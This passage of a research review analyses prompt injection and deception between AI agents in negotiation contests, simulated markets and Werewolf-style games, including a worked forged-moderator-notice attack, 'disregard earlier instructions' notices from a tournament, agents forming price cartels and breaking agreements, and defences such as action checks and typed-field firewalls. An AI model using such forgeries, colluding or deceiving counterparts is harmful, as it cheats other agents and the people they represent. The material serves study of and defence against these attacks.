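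The contest produced the data for a better test. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to publish every transcript along with the prompts, and a researcher could use them to compare the opponents that answered the forged request with those that ignored it. That comparison would be imperfect, because an agent that reveals its limit may also bargain badly in other ways. Rerunning the final without the forged message in the prompt would be a cleaner test, and 1,176 more negotiations with GPT-4o-mini would cost little.

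### Warmth and dominance

The contest says more about tone, because every entry had one. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and force. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and agreed well with the model. The team then estimated

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Dominance}_i + \epsilon_{ij},$$

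where $Y_{ij}$ is the result of agent $i$ in negotiation $j$.

Warm agents claimed and created more value than cold ones, earned more points and left a better impression. Dominant agents also claimed more value. Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more agreements. In negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones.

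A simple identity shows how much this can matter. Since a failed price negotiation scores zero, an agent's average is

$$\bar{v} = r \times \bar{v}_{\text{deal}},$$

where $r$ is the share of its negotiations that end in a deal and $\bar{v}_{\text{deal}}$ is its average gain when they do. In the chair negotiation, $r$ ranged from 40% to 86% across agents. An agent at the top of that range that gains $10 per deal averages $8.60. An agent at the bottom would have to gain $21.50 per deal to match it.

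MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, an entry whose prompt called for lies, threats and personal attacks, and that it struggled to claim value as a result. Therapist 2.0 was instructed to put building rapport first, then use what it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and making a good impression.

This suggests how learning an opponent's limit could help an agent more than toughness does. A dominant agent loses deals partly because it doesn't know when to stop pushing. An agent that has read its opponent's limit can push right up to it, gaining more per deal without closing fewer deals. If Inject+Voss won this way, its transcripts should show many deals that closed just inside the limit the opponent revealed.

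The warmth results are also correlations. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. Still, the pattern is based on hundreds of agents, while the published case for injection rests mainly on one. Most entrants didn't anticipate the pattern. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became colder and more dominant after they saw the preliminary results.

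### Injection in a simulated market

Bansal and colleagues could measure the effect of injection directly because they wrote the attacks and changed one thing at a time. In Magentic Marketplace, an assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent acts for each business. The assistant searches for businesses, asks questions, receives proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

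The customer's benefit from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, and $F$ is 1 if the business supplies everything the customer wants and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a meal usually costs $20, so that $V$ is $40. A customer who pays $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22. One who pays $18 at a restaurant without the parking they asked for loses $18, because a partial match is worth nothing.

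The manipulation experiment gave a business one of six descriptions. The control was honest but florid. Three used false marketing: awards and certificates the business did not have; invented reviews and a false claim of 50,000 satisfied customers; and a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two were the mild and strong forged system messages described earlier. The researchers ran each condition five times, in a market for Mexican restaurants and a market for building contractors, and counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

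| Model | False marketing | Forged system messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Payments rose | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Payments rose, especially with false awards and reviews | Often took every payment |
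| Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially with false awards and reviews | Often took every payment |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for its results to mean much. The mean payment dropped to 1.6 in the affected Gemini condition. InfoQ (2025) describes this as a drop in payments to honest businesses, in which case the attacker would have received at most 1.4 of the three.

This is good evidence that injected text can win sales. The honest description shows what the business would have earned without the injected text, and in the vulnerable models the difference was as large as it could be. The evidence on resistance is narrower because each attack had one basic wording, and Sonnet 4.5 might have failed against another. All of these models have since been replaced, so the table is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

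The strong forged message contained much the same scare stories as the food-poisoning description, including contamination at rival restaurants. Gemini resisted these stories when they appeared as advertising but was partly swayed when they appeared as a system alert, probably because of the alert's false authority. However, the forged message also named a specific rival and added accusations of fraud, so the two texts differed in more than their format.

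Payment counts measure the attacker's gain but not the customer's loss. If the manipulative restaurant suits the customer and charges a normal price, the diverted payment does the customer little harm and mostly hurts honest competitors. If the restaurant lacks something the customer needs, the customer loses the whole price.

Bansal and colleagues also found a bias toward first proposals that was larger than most of these effects. Assistants accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every manipulation, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions, so a business dealing with it would have gained far more from replying quickly than from forging a notice.

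The two weaknesses may also combine. If an injected description stops an assistant from contacting rivals, the attacker's proposal arrives first, and an assistant that rarely waits for a second proposal won't learn what the rivals would have offered. The market experiments tested manipulation and speed separately, so it is unknown how much one amplifies the other.

### Pressure and lies without injection

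An opponent can also win by pressure alone. The experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2, are now mainly of historical interest, but they usefully compared the same model playing the same game with and without instructions to feign desperation or hostility. The gain from begging was therefore an effect of the persona. Hostility failed to raise average payoffs because too many negotiations collapsed, which is also why The Art of the Deal did badly.

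*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, a 2025 study of a similar buying and selling game, shows how begging can work. A seller with a cost of 40 opens at 80, pleads that it needs the sale, and says that going lower would mean defaulting on its loans. The buyer, whose maximum is 60, reasons privately that it could push the price down further but that the seller might walk away "out of desperation or dignity". It accepts 50, an even split between the seller's cost and its own maximum. The buyer treats the pleading as information about the risk of losing the deal, so this kind of pressure looks more like deception than an order.

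In later work at Microsoft, Huang, Payne and colleagues looked for lies that people would be unlikely to think of. For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, they had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about a dozen negotiating tactics, some 30,000 in all. One tactic cites a treaty that caps the price of coffee. Another claims that the buyer's payment software has hit a mathematical limit, an idea drawn from an article about neural networks. These tactics are deception within the game and contain no orders to the other model or forged notices.

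Huang and colleagues used a simplified market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. The two had five turns. The researchers counted a seller as vulnerable if it sold below $4 a bean. Selling all ten beans at $2 each, for instance, would bring in $20 for beans the seller valued at $40.

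A GPT-5 buyer armed with these tactics caused losses in 0.5% of negotiations against GPT-5, 0.2% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% against the much smaller Qwen3-4B. For comparison, GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without the tactics and neither side ever took a loss. If losses happened anyway at a rate of 0.5%, the chance of a clean run that long would be

$$(1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 0.7\%,$$

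so the tactics very probably did cause GPT-5's losses. The same calculation for a rate of 0.2% gives about 13.5%. Gemini's few losses could easily be ordinary mistakes, especially since the comparison runs used GPT-5 as the seller. For Qwen3-4B, too, some of the 17.1% may be losses that it would have made against any buyer.

The title's claim that such strategies "break" agents fits the small model much better than the two larger ones. But the averages may understate the danger. They cover thousands of tactics, while a real attacker would reuse the few that worked. They also leave out sellers that lose most of their profit but still avoid a loss, such as one that drops its price from $6 to $4.10 because of a false story.

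Huang and colleagues report that the models handled familiar tactics well, holding their price against standard appeals to authority and sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning. The researchers suggest that odd stories succeed because training doesn't prepare models to respond to them, and because a helpful model engages with the story. Defences that rely on recognising known injections have a similar weakness, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of attack on the same sellers.

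### What agents write without a script

In all these studies, people or a strategy generator supplied the tactics. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, lets the agents choose their own tactics. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent manages a vending machine at the same location and can email its competitors.

An early run with Claude Opus 4.6 produced a price cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude congratulated itself on its coordination. Claude also deliberately steered its competitors to expensive suppliers.

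In a mid-2026 run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year, all writing under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost each of them $1.50, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller on the street.

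According to Vending Times, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its competitors. Three models are far too few to establish that breaking agreements is profitable. Opus 5 may have been better at stocking and pricing, and the number of agreements each agent broke also depends on how many it made. To isolate the effect of the emails, Andon Labs would have to compare these runs with others in which the agents share a street but can't write to each other.

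These tactics are all in-game deception. The agents broke promises and gave misleading advice, and their competitors acted on false beliefs about the market. *LLM Rationalis?*, a December 2025 study of bargaining, found similar deception on a smaller scale. Some models invented better offers from elsewhere to strengthen their position, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most.

### Comparing the designs

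The studies differ most in who wrote the hostile text and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Who chose the tactic | What the target knew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Human entrants | The scenario, its own entrant's advice and the clean-slate instruction | Other entrants' agents |
| Bansal and colleagues | The experimenters | The customer's needs and the aim of buying cheaply | An honest description |
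| Huang and colleagues | A language model, working from encyclopedia articles | Its own valuation and aim | GPT-5 against itself without the tactics |
| Bianchi and colleagues | The experimenters, through a persona | The rules and its private number | The same model without the persona |
| Andon Labs, as Vending Times reports | The competing agents | That rival machines shared its street | The other agents in the same run |

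Only Bansal and colleagues compare injected text with honest text in the same channel. Their result supports a causal claim about product descriptions, which the attacker writes in advance as a single block of text. A negotiator, by contrast, can read the target's reply and try again. The MIT contest had this back-and-forth and a human adversary trying to win a prize, which makes it closer to real competition, but it had no control.

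None of the five compares a target that has been warned about hostile messages with one that hasn't. In the MIT contest, some entrants effectively wrote a warning for their own agents, such as NegoMate's instruction to hide its analysis, which may have protected it from Inject+Voss. The two agents met twice in each scenario of the final, so this would be easy to check.

The trained attackers of Wang and colleagues fall outside this comparison because a search procedure chose their messages. Such a search can show how badly a target can be made to bargain, but it does not measure how often an opponent would find such a message in a contest with one attempt. Inject+Voss falls between a search and a single attempt. Its author practised in a sandbox on the same model he would later face, then had to submit one prompt that played all 196 opponents unchanged.

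## What do such messages do in games of hidden roles and alliances?

Inject+Voss wrote to one opponent at a time, and an opponent that fell for its forged message hurt only itself. In Werewolf and similar games, every surviving player reads the same public text and then votes on whom to remove, so one player's mistake can lose the game for its whole team.

A forged notice is also harder to dismiss in these games. A buyer haggling over a chair could safely ignore any official-looking notice that arrived partway through, but a Werewolf player needs the moderator's announcements to learn who died in the night and what role they had. False statements are not a warning sign either, since some players have a reason to lie throughout the game.

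Entrants in at least one tournament later described using forged moderator notices and injected orders, but gave no figure for how often these worked. Most studies of such games measure lying rather than these tactics.

### How a forged notice could change a vote

Suppose a game under Game Arena's rules is down to five players: two werewolves, the Seer and two ordinary villagers. The werewolves win once they equal the other side in number, so the villagers lose if they vote out one of their own. The Seer identified one of the werewolves during the night and tells everyone in the morning. If both villagers believe the Seer, they vote the werewolf out together, three to two.

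The accused werewolf gets to speak before the vote. It writes a short denial, followed by a passage formatted like the moderator's announcements. In that passage, it claims that a software fault gave the Seer a false result, tells the players to disregard the result, and asks them to acknowledge the correction in their next message.

The harness stores all of this as one public statement and adds it to the other four agents' prompts, in the same log as the genuine announcements. The second werewolf knows the notice is false but has no reason to object. The Seer may object, but it can't prove that the moderator never corrects a result. One villager's model mistakes the passage for a real announcement and acknowledges it, so the "correction" appears in the log again, this time from a player with no obvious motive to lie. This villager then decides that the Seer has misled the group and votes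 with the werewolves. The group eliminates the Seer by three votes to two, which leaves two werewolves against two villagers, so the werewolves win.

The werewolf needed to fool only one of the two villagers. If each has an independent chance $q$ of obeying the notice, the forgery succeeds with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^2,$$

which is 19% when $q$ is 10%. If both villagers run on the same model, they will tend to fall for it together or not at all, and the figure will be closer to 10%. Earlier in the game the werewolf might have to turn more votes, and more players would be there to expose it.

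If one player obeys the notice, others may also vote the same way. Players in Game Arena vote one after another, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the final vote largely reflects conformity with the group and is a poor guide to each player's own conclusions. A second villager could therefore switch sides without believing the notice.

The accused werewolf could instead claim to be the real Seer and say that its accuser is a werewolf. The villagers would then have to judge between the two claims by earlier votes and by what each player said and when. If one villager chose wrongly, the Seer would be voted out by the same three votes to two.

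If the villagers knew that the accused werewolf wrote both messages, the Seer claim might still work, but the forged notice would be worthless. The real Seer can answer a rival claim with evidence from the game, but to answer the notice it has to argue about what the game's software can do.

### A game that turned on one false claim

A player in a nearly hopeless position can win with a false claim. *The Perfect Bluff* (Yui, 2026) describes a Game Arena match in which the Seer, played by Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, identified a werewolf on the first night. The Seer kept its role secret and tried to persuade the village by criticising the werewolf's behaviour. The other players found this suspicious and voted the Seer out, seven to one.

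By the fourth day, the same werewolf, played by Gemini 3 Pro, was alone against three villagers who were all leaning towards removing it. It claimed to be the Doctor and listed whom it had protected each night. The list matched every public event, and the werewolf explained one death by the rule that the Doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row. The real Doctor objected at once, but described that death less clearly.

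One villager, played by GPT-5.2, believed the werewolf. The vote tied two to two, and under Game Arena's rules a tie removes nobody. The next day's vote also tied. The werewolf then killed the other villager who had voted against it, and GPT-5.2 helped it vote out the real Doctor. If GPT-5.2 had voted the other way on the fourth day, the village would have voted out the werewolf three to one and won.

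This was entirely in-game deception. The werewolf used the moderator's genuine announcements as evidence for a false story and never pretended to be the moderator. GPT-5.2 cited the story's consistency as its reason. Yui reports finding no other bluff like it in a dataset of more than 31,000 games, so it shows how effective a lie can be at best rather than the usual effect.

### Forged notices at the Werewolf AGI-thon

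The best record of injection in a social game comes from the Werewolf AGI-thon, the San Francisco tournament of autumn 2024 in which Team 14's bot invented a second Seer. The rules on the event's *About* page let entrants trick other agents however they liked, and explicitly allowed them to impersonate the moderator. They banned only crashing the game and hacking its software. Every agent ran on Llama 3.1 70B, so the entrants competed through their code and prompts.

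Agents posted messages of up to 200 words in a public room. The moderator could also write to each player privately, and the werewolves had a private group. An agent had one minute to respond. If it failed to vote in time, the moderator chose a random move for it and penalised it.

Nadkarni, Jiang and colleagues, who collected the data for Sentient, describe three kinds of forged notice:

- One agent posed as the moderator and announced a points system. Werewolves would supposedly earn points by revealing themselves early, and villagers were to vote for anyone who confessed.
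- Another announced new rules that required players to state their roles. Villagers, including the Seer and the Doctor, had to answer truthfully, while werewolves had to say they were villagers.
- A third pretended that the game had ended and a new one had begun. It told players to disregard all earlier instructions and reply in a set way, and threatened them if they didn't.

These notices would help different sides. A villager who votes for a confessed werewolf is playing well, while the werewolf loses by obeying. This contradicts Nadkarni and colleagues' claim that the points system pushed everyone to act against their own interests. Forced disclosure helps the werewolves, and can do so even if no votes change, because they learn which players to target at night.

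*AGI-thon Werewolf Agent Team 5 Implementation* describes an agent whose injected orders also depended on its role. As a werewolf, the agent tried to make the others repeat an innocent player's name, hoping they would vote for that player. As a villager, it tried to make the werewolves confess and kept a list of those that did. Since both sides had a use for injection, a player that noticed an attack couldn't conclude that the attacker was a werewolf.

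### Tactics aimed at language models

Other entrants gave no orders but still relied on their opponents being language models. The agent in *Team 1 submission* posted invented "inner thoughts" that estimated each player's role and always gave itself a 100% chance of being a villager. Its designers expected other models to take these thoughts as genuine. The posts imitated the speaker's private reasoning, whereas Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning imitated the target's. Other players still had to decide whether to believe the posts, so the posts count as in-game deception.

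The winning entry, described in *Team 6 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, used a reassuring, diplomatic tone. Its designers chose phrases they thought were common in Llama's training data, and they had found that these phrases made other models more trusting. This is pressure in the sense used earlier, and it might also work on a person, although a person wouldn't share the speaker's training data.

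In *Team 13 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, Hu, Kanodia and colleagues report that their agent began every round by saying the Seer had privately confirmed it was a villager. The rules described no private channel through which the Seer could have done so. Like Team 14's second Seer, the claim contradicted instructions that every agent had received.

### What the tournament's results show

Nadkarni and colleagues removed the agents that used injection before running the games in their published dataset. This made sense because they wanted examples of good play for training other models, but their win rates therefore can't be used to judge whether injection worked.

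The dataset shows how the game went without injection. Eight agents played 1,124 games, and the werewolves won 65% of them. The best agent's team won 46.3% of its games. The third-place agent, with 44.1%, was identical to the simplest starter code, which passed the whole chat history to the model and asked for a response. More elaborate designs therefore gained little, and a strongly effective injection would probably have stood out against these results.

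Role assignment affected the ranking more than most design choices did. With an equal share of roles, each agent would have been a werewolf 281 times, but OttoAgent was one only 188 times. It finished fifth with a win rate of 42.2%. If it had played an equal share of roles and kept its actual win rates as a werewolf and as a villager, it would have won about 45% of its games, enough for second place if the others' results were corrected the same way. Anyone comparing agents with and without injection would have to compare them role by role, because chance differences in role assignment could hide the effect of injection or be mistaken for it.

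The tournament rankings offer some indirect evidence. Team 14's bot came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. Its designer noticed that the top teams summarised other agents' messages before their models read them, to guard against injection, and thought that this had also removed many of the bot's lies. That is plausible, but teams could revise their agents between rounds, and stronger opponents alone could explain the fall. The winning team also extracted only game-relevant information from incoming messages, but it changed several other things too, so its victory can't show how much the filtering helped.

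In the published code for *Team 28 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, the agent reads the sender's name from a header that arrived with each message. Any agent could therefore have identified a forged notice with ordinary code, however official the text looked. The forgery could work only against agents that dropped the sender's name when they built the prompt, or whose models gave more weight to the look of the text than to the name beside it.

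Several entrants prepared for attacks. Hu and colleagues built a classifier to detect messages that impersonated the moderator. *Team 30 submission for Werewofl AGI-thon* describes limiting how much text from other players reached the model, and dropping the idea of a banned-word list after a few experiments showed no benefit.

When Team 5's agent was a werewolf, it read only the moderator's messages because its designers considered it dangerous even to read what other players wrote. Team 14's bot also ignored nearly everything the other players said, but because its designer thought the discussion carried little information. A tournament can't measure much persuasion between agents that don't read each other's arguments, so the threat of injection can change what it measures even if no injection succeeds.

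### Deception rates and injection rates

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

$$D = \frac{\text{false statements}}{\text{all statements}}, \qquad I = \frac{\text{injection attempts}}{\text{all messages}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{attempts the target obeyed}}{\text{injection attempts}}.$$

$D$ is the deception rate, $I$ is the injection rate and $A$ is the attack success rate. If agents lie skilfully but never inject instructions, $D$ could be high while $I$ is zero. A forged notice would normally raise both $D$ and $I$ because it is also a false statement. A bare order to vote for someone is neither true nor false, so a judge who checks statements for truth would miss it.

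Most of the available work concerns $D$, though this depends heavily on the definition. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few hidden impostors try to keep the rest of a spaceship's crew from voting them out. The impostors deceived mostly by equivocating, that is, by being vague or evasive, and told few outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their win rates.

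*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests ways of detecting deception from inside a model, defines it more strictly. It draws on games between seven models in an Among Us environment that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso released in 2025. Another model compared each public statement with what the speaker knew, in two separate passes, and the researchers kept only statements on which both passes agreed. They excluded statements that were misleading but contained no false assertion. This leaves out much of what Milkowski counted as deception, so the same transcript could have a much lower deception rate under this definition than under Milkowski's.

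The resulting 6,464 statements can't be used to estimate how often players lie without being told to. Crew members rarely lied, so the researchers produced 1,616 false crew statements by replaying situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. *Telling FIBS* calls these "injected completions", but the researchers gave the instruction to the speaker's own model, and no player injected instructions into another.

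The environment sends each model a summary of the game as a user message. For 4,800 of the statements, the system prompt included a clause stating that the harness, not a player, had written this message. The researchers doubt that the clause made much difference. It could even do harm if a hostile player forged a notice and the summary quoted it, because the model would have been told that the harness wrote the surrounding text.

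Researchers can't settle what counts as deception by reading a model's private reasoning either. Team 1's designers hid the werewolf role from their own model whenever it wrote in the public chat, so it wouldn't give itself away. The model then sincerely claimed to be a villager. A judge who knew the player's role would call the statement false, but a researcher who read the model's reasoning would find no intention to deceive.

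Counting injections is harder still, because orders are a normal part of these games. Milkowski found that impostors and crew both relied mainly on directive language, which tries to get others to do something. "Vote for Blue" is usually a proposal. It becomes an injected order if the speaker expects the model reading it to carry it out without weighing it, and that may not be clear from the wording alone. A forged notice is easier to count, since a researcher can check whether the moderator sent it.

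Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* tracks how votes shift after each message in Werewolf. Seven models played in pairs, with ten matches for each pair, or 210 in total. Tracking votes measures influence directly, which is useful for studying injection, but it would not distinguish a sound argument from a lie or a forged notice. *WOLF* measures separately how well agents lie and how well they detect lies, but we can't infer from either ability whether an agent will obey a message that it takes to be from the moderator.

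### What the largest arenas recorded

The largest collections of games come from Game Arena and the MindGames challenge, a 2025 competition that received 944 agents from 76 teams. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes four games that ran on the platform introduced in *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). One was Secret Mafia, a six-player game related to Werewolf in which agents argue in free text and vote by writing a player's number in brackets. The mafia members share a private channel.

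| Source | Amount of play | Who reads the messages | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadkarni and colleagues | 1,124 Werewolf games | All players; werewolves also have a private group | Wins in each role, without agents that used injection |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 31,472 Werewolf games | All surviving players | Wins in each role, survival and voting |
| *MINDGAMES* | 6,214 Secret Mafia games | All surviving players; the mafia also have a private channel | Wins, ratings and invalid moves |
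| Milkowski | 1,100 Among Us games | Players at a meeting | Kinds of speech, equivocation and wins |
| *Telling FIBS* | 6,464 Among Us statements | Players at a meeting | False statements |

None of the counts in the last column measures injections, so some may still have taken place. Game Arena filters messages for violent or otherwise inappropriate language, and a politely worded forged notice would pass.

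Game Arena's records could show whether models forge moderator notices without anyone suggesting it. Its designers wrote the same kind of prompt for every model, so the idea would have to come from the model itself. They have also released the complete games, with the players' private reasoning where available. A researcher could search the public messages for text that imitates the moderator, then check the next votes and the reasoning behind them. If a player wrote in private that the moderator had cancelled the Seer's result, and no such announcement existed, that would be strong evidence that a forgery had worked. A changed vote alone would be much weaker evidence, since players change their votes for many reasons.

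A low count would be weak evidence of how vulnerable the models are, because it might only mean that these models seldom try such attacks under an ordinary prompt. In the MindGames challenge, several teams found that their models tended to avoid outright lies even when playing as mafia members. At the AGI-thon, by contrast, people designed the attacks and wrote them into their agents.

Many of the MindGames games also went wrong for other reasons, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the final stage of Secret Mafia, 444 of 882 games contained at least one error, mostly an invalid move. Among agents built on small models, the top-ranked one had an opponent make an error in 129 of its 130 games, and that error ended the game in 61 of them. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects the ability to survive other agents' failures.

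Those failures could also hide attacks. An agent in Secret Mafia gets one retry after an invalid move and is eliminated if the retry is also invalid. A message that made opponents answer in the wrong format could therefore eliminate them. The published statistics record which agent made the error, so the victim would look error-prone and the attacker reliable. There is no evidence that this happened, and ordinary incompetence could explain the invalid moves, but the error counts can't rule it out.

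A similar gap exists in the challenge's game of alliances, a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the agents exchange public messages, then privately choose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others. An agent that betrays a cooperating partner gains at the partner's expense. If an agent's choice is invalid, the harness replaces it with cooperation. An opponent that could make another agent's reply invalid would therefore get the cooperation it wanted, and the game would still appear free of errors. *MINDGAMES* reports no errors in 1,012 final-stage games and attributes this partly to the automatic replacement.

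The AIWolf Contest, a long-running Werewolf competition, would be harder to investigate because each entrant's agent runs on the entrant's own computer. The organisers' server can record what every player says, but not the prompt that an agent's code builds from those messages. If an agent ignored a forged notice, the organisers couldn't tell whether the model had recognised the forgery or never received the notice.

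## How do filters and channel design change the results?

The AGI-thon entrants who cleaned up incoming messages did so only for their own agents. An arena's organisers can change the harness for every player, to mark, rewrite or block an opponent's text, restrict what the channel carries, or check a move before it counts. Few researchers have run the same game with and without such a measure, and fewer still have done so with hostile messages. Most published figures come from assistants that read documents and use tools.

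### Checking the move before it counts

The test closest to an arena is a set of price negotiations in *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026). A seller agent with a price floor of 90 faced 50 hostile buyers with a price cap of 120, once with software checking its actions and once without. There were five types of buyer, with ten of each. One type invented personal crises to push the price below the floor, another tried to get the seller's bank details, and a third sent injected orders. The other two types stayed vague or wasted time. In the checked runs, the software compared each action the seller proposed with the seller's price floor and permissions before the buyer received it. If the seller offered 85, the software raised the offer to 90 and the talks continued.

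Without the check, a seller running on GPT-5.4 took at least one forbidden action in 88% of negotiations, and only 12% ended in a deal that broke no rule. With the check, no forbidden action got through and 96% ended in a valid deal. A separate run compared weaker versions of the same idea:

| Measure | Violations | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Policy reminders in the seller's prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
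| A price floor only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Blocking forbidden moves | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| Blocking and correcting them | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Reminding the seller of the rules didn't help at all. Blocking stopped every violation but lost about a third of the deals, because a blocked seller still had to find an acceptable move before the rounds ran out.

Shi and colleagues don't report results for each type of buyer, so it is unclear how much of this concerns injection. The checked seller also earned less. Its average margin above the floor, before a small penalty for each round, works out at about 18.6, compared with 27.5 for the unchecked seller. Part of the difference is spurious, because the unchecked seller sometimes agreed to prices outside the buyer's budget, and the reward formula counts a sale below the floor as zero rather than as a loss.

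In the 40/60 game, such a check would limit the damage from a forged notice but not prevent it. Suppose the notice persuades the buyer to accept 75. The harness has the buyer's limit of 60, so it corrects the price to 60. The buyer then gains nothing instead of losing 15, but the seller gains 20, which is the whole surplus from the deal. If the seller instead steals the buyer's limit and uses it to obtain a price of 59, the check does not change the price. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could work out where the correction applies and hold its offers there, but they did not test this.

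By correcting loss-making deals, the check also hides differences in how well models avoid them on their own. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which involved no injection, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. The experimenters deliberately left out such safeguards so that they could observe these mistakes.

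### Removing the words

An arena can rule out injected sentences by letting agents exchange only numbers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes how automated negotiation worked this way before language models. Two studies have compared language models with and without written messages, both using ordinary opponents.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models bargained over a quantity and a payment, each against a copy of itself. Removing the messages, which left only offers and decisions to accept or reject, lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4%. The share of the largest available gain that the pairs captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The messages evidently helped the weaker models reach deals, since without them the agreement rate of the three weakest fell from 96.8% to 90.6%, while the three strongest still agreed every time.

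*LLM Rationalis?* found that removing text made almost no difference in a simpler game about the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 negotiations against themselves, and removing the text moved their median prices by at most $500. People settled at a median of $230,000 with and without text. Some of the models' sellers revealed their lowest price early even when they could send only numbers, by offering it. A numeric channel therefore stops an opponent from ordering an agent to reveal its limit, but the agent may still reveal it through its offers.

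Numerical messages still leave some room for manipulation if the sender controls how they are presented. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) defines an attack on pricing agents that contains no instructions and leaves the underlying market data unchanged. The attacker may change the format or precision of the numbers, reorder the entries, or add a comment. An arena can remove most of this freedom by storing each offer as a plain number and printing all offers in a fixed format and order.

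### Rewriting messages with a second model

A less drastic option is to keep the conversation but have another model reword the messages. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects ordinary play in Werewolf. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one player's messages rewritten. Some rewrites kept roughly the original style, and others used simpler or more elaborate language. Further replays changed how polite the player was.

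Language models can respond differently to identical prompts, so the researchers also replayed the days without rewriting anything, which alone changed 14.2% of the other players' votes. A neutral paraphrase changed slightly fewer votes, but the difference could easily be chance. Simpler or more elaborate language changed about 4 percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No version changed how much the other players trusted the speaker.

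A neutral paraphrase therefore seems to do little harm to legitimate play, at least in this game. But the conditions were favourable, because the rewriter received the game software's structured record of what each message was meant to do, such as accusing a player or recommending an action. Most arenas have only the text. Hints are also hard to rewrite. When Li and colleagues had 13 messages rewritten indirectly, both human judges agreed that the meaning had survived in only one, though one judge was much stricter than the other.

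They did not test injection, so we can only infer how paraphrasing would affect it. A rewriter that reports speech in the third person should help against forged notices. If the seller writes a fake announcement that the organisers have approved 75, the buyer receives "The seller says that the organisers have approved 75". The message still contains the false claim, but it no longer looks official. Ye and colleagues' experiments with reworded forgeries suggest that this could matter a great deal.

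A plain order such as "Vote for Blue" would get through the rewriter because it looks like an ordinary proposal, which a faithful rewriter has to keep. The rewriter is also a language model that reads the attacker's messages, so the attacker can try to give it orders too. A rewriter that makes all agents sound the same also removes any advantage an agent gained from its tone. That loss might matter more in the MIT competition, where warm agents reached more agreements, than it did in Werewolf.

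### Turning messages into typed fields

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert each message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type, price per night and date. An ordinary program then discards anything the form doesn't allow, such as a price that isn't a number or a room type that isn't on a fixed list. Names can't come from a fixed list, so the program replaces them with labels such as "hotel_3". The receiving agent never reads the original text, so an order hidden in a hotel's name doesn't reach it. An attacker may fool the model that fills in the form, but the result must still pass the program's checks.

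They tested the converter on personal assistants that dealt with travel, insurance and property agents, some of them hostile. Conversations between agents are closer to an arena than document tests are, but these agents weren't competing for a score. The table shows attempts to manipulate the assistant in the travel tasks. The defenses were the converter and a second filter that makes the user's private data less precise before the assistant receives it. The last two columns give the share of required planning steps that the assistant covered.

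| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before | After | Task coverage, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.3% | 90.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 94.3% | 98.1% |

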